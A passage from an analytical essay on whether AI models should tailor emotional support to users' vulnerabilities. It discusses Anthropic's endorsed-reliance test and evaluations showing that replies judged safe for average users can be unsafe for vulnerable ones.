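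The paper is a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and it doesn't show that anxious and avoidant users need different treatment. It acknowledges that a legitimate change of preference is hard to tell from undue influence. It also calls for systems that watch for harmful patterns in users' psychology and help users recognise them. Such systems could protect people, but they require some of the same monitoring that makes inferred tailoring objectionable.

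Anthropic proposes a test for this conflict in the constitution it published for its assistant Claude in January 2026. The test is whether people would endorse their reliance on Claude if they thought about it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case relying on Claude is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while helping them find other sources.

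The test is better than obeying the latest request, and it doesn't let a company decide alone what is good for someone. For the anxious woman, the assistant would weigh both the comfort she wants tonight and her likely regret about spending the evening asking the same question. But an assistant usually hears from her only when she is upset, so it has to guess what she would think on a calmer day. It would be more reliable to ask her on such a day and let her choose her own limits.

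### When a generally safe reply is unsafe for someone

The best argument against uniform rules is that a reply can be safe for most people and harmful to a few. Kempermann and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, tested this with advice on money and health from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evaluators who knew nothing about the user rated the replies safer than evaluators who knew the user's circumstances did. For highly vulnerable users, the score for the same replies fell from 5 out of 7 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe).

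The same thing could happen with emotional support. "Take some time for yourself tonight" is harmless advice for most people, but it could encourage further withdrawal in someone who has already stopped answering friends' calls. A company that judged the reply without knowing who received it would miss the problem.

Other evaluations support this. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025) tested six models on 14,000 scenarios in sensitive areas of life and found that safety scores rose by 43.2% when the models had information about the user's background. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit, the risk depended on the kind of vulnerability, although insecure attachment was not among the highest-risk kinds. A developer who tests only with an average user can therefore badly misjudge how safe a model is for the people most at risk.

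None of this shows that an assistant should infer attachment style. The information that mattered in the first two evaluations was mostly about people's circumstances, such as their health or finances, which they can state. One policy for everyone can tell the assistant to consider such facts whenever a user mentions them. If the woman writes that she has already asked three friends about the message and can't stop thinking about it, she has chosen to give the assistant the information it needs to respond well.

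But people may not volunteer enough context. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added the context that users said they would disclose, and the safety scores did not improve significantly. This weakens the case for relying on volunteered context, at least for questions about money and health. Reassurance-seeking is partly an exception, since the assistant can see the repeated question in the conversation. In the avoidant loop, what matters most is the conversation the man hasn't had with his wife, which the assistant would know about only if he mentioned it.

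An assistant can ask about what it doesn't know. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* also tested a system that chose which background facts to request. The system raised safety scores by up to 31.6% with an average of 2.7 questions. Three personal questions would be too many for someone who only wanted to know about notice periods. But when anyone asks about losing their job, the assistant could answer in full and then ask one optional question, such as whether they have someone to talk it over with before tomorrow. An avoidant user can ignore the question without the assistant needing to know why.
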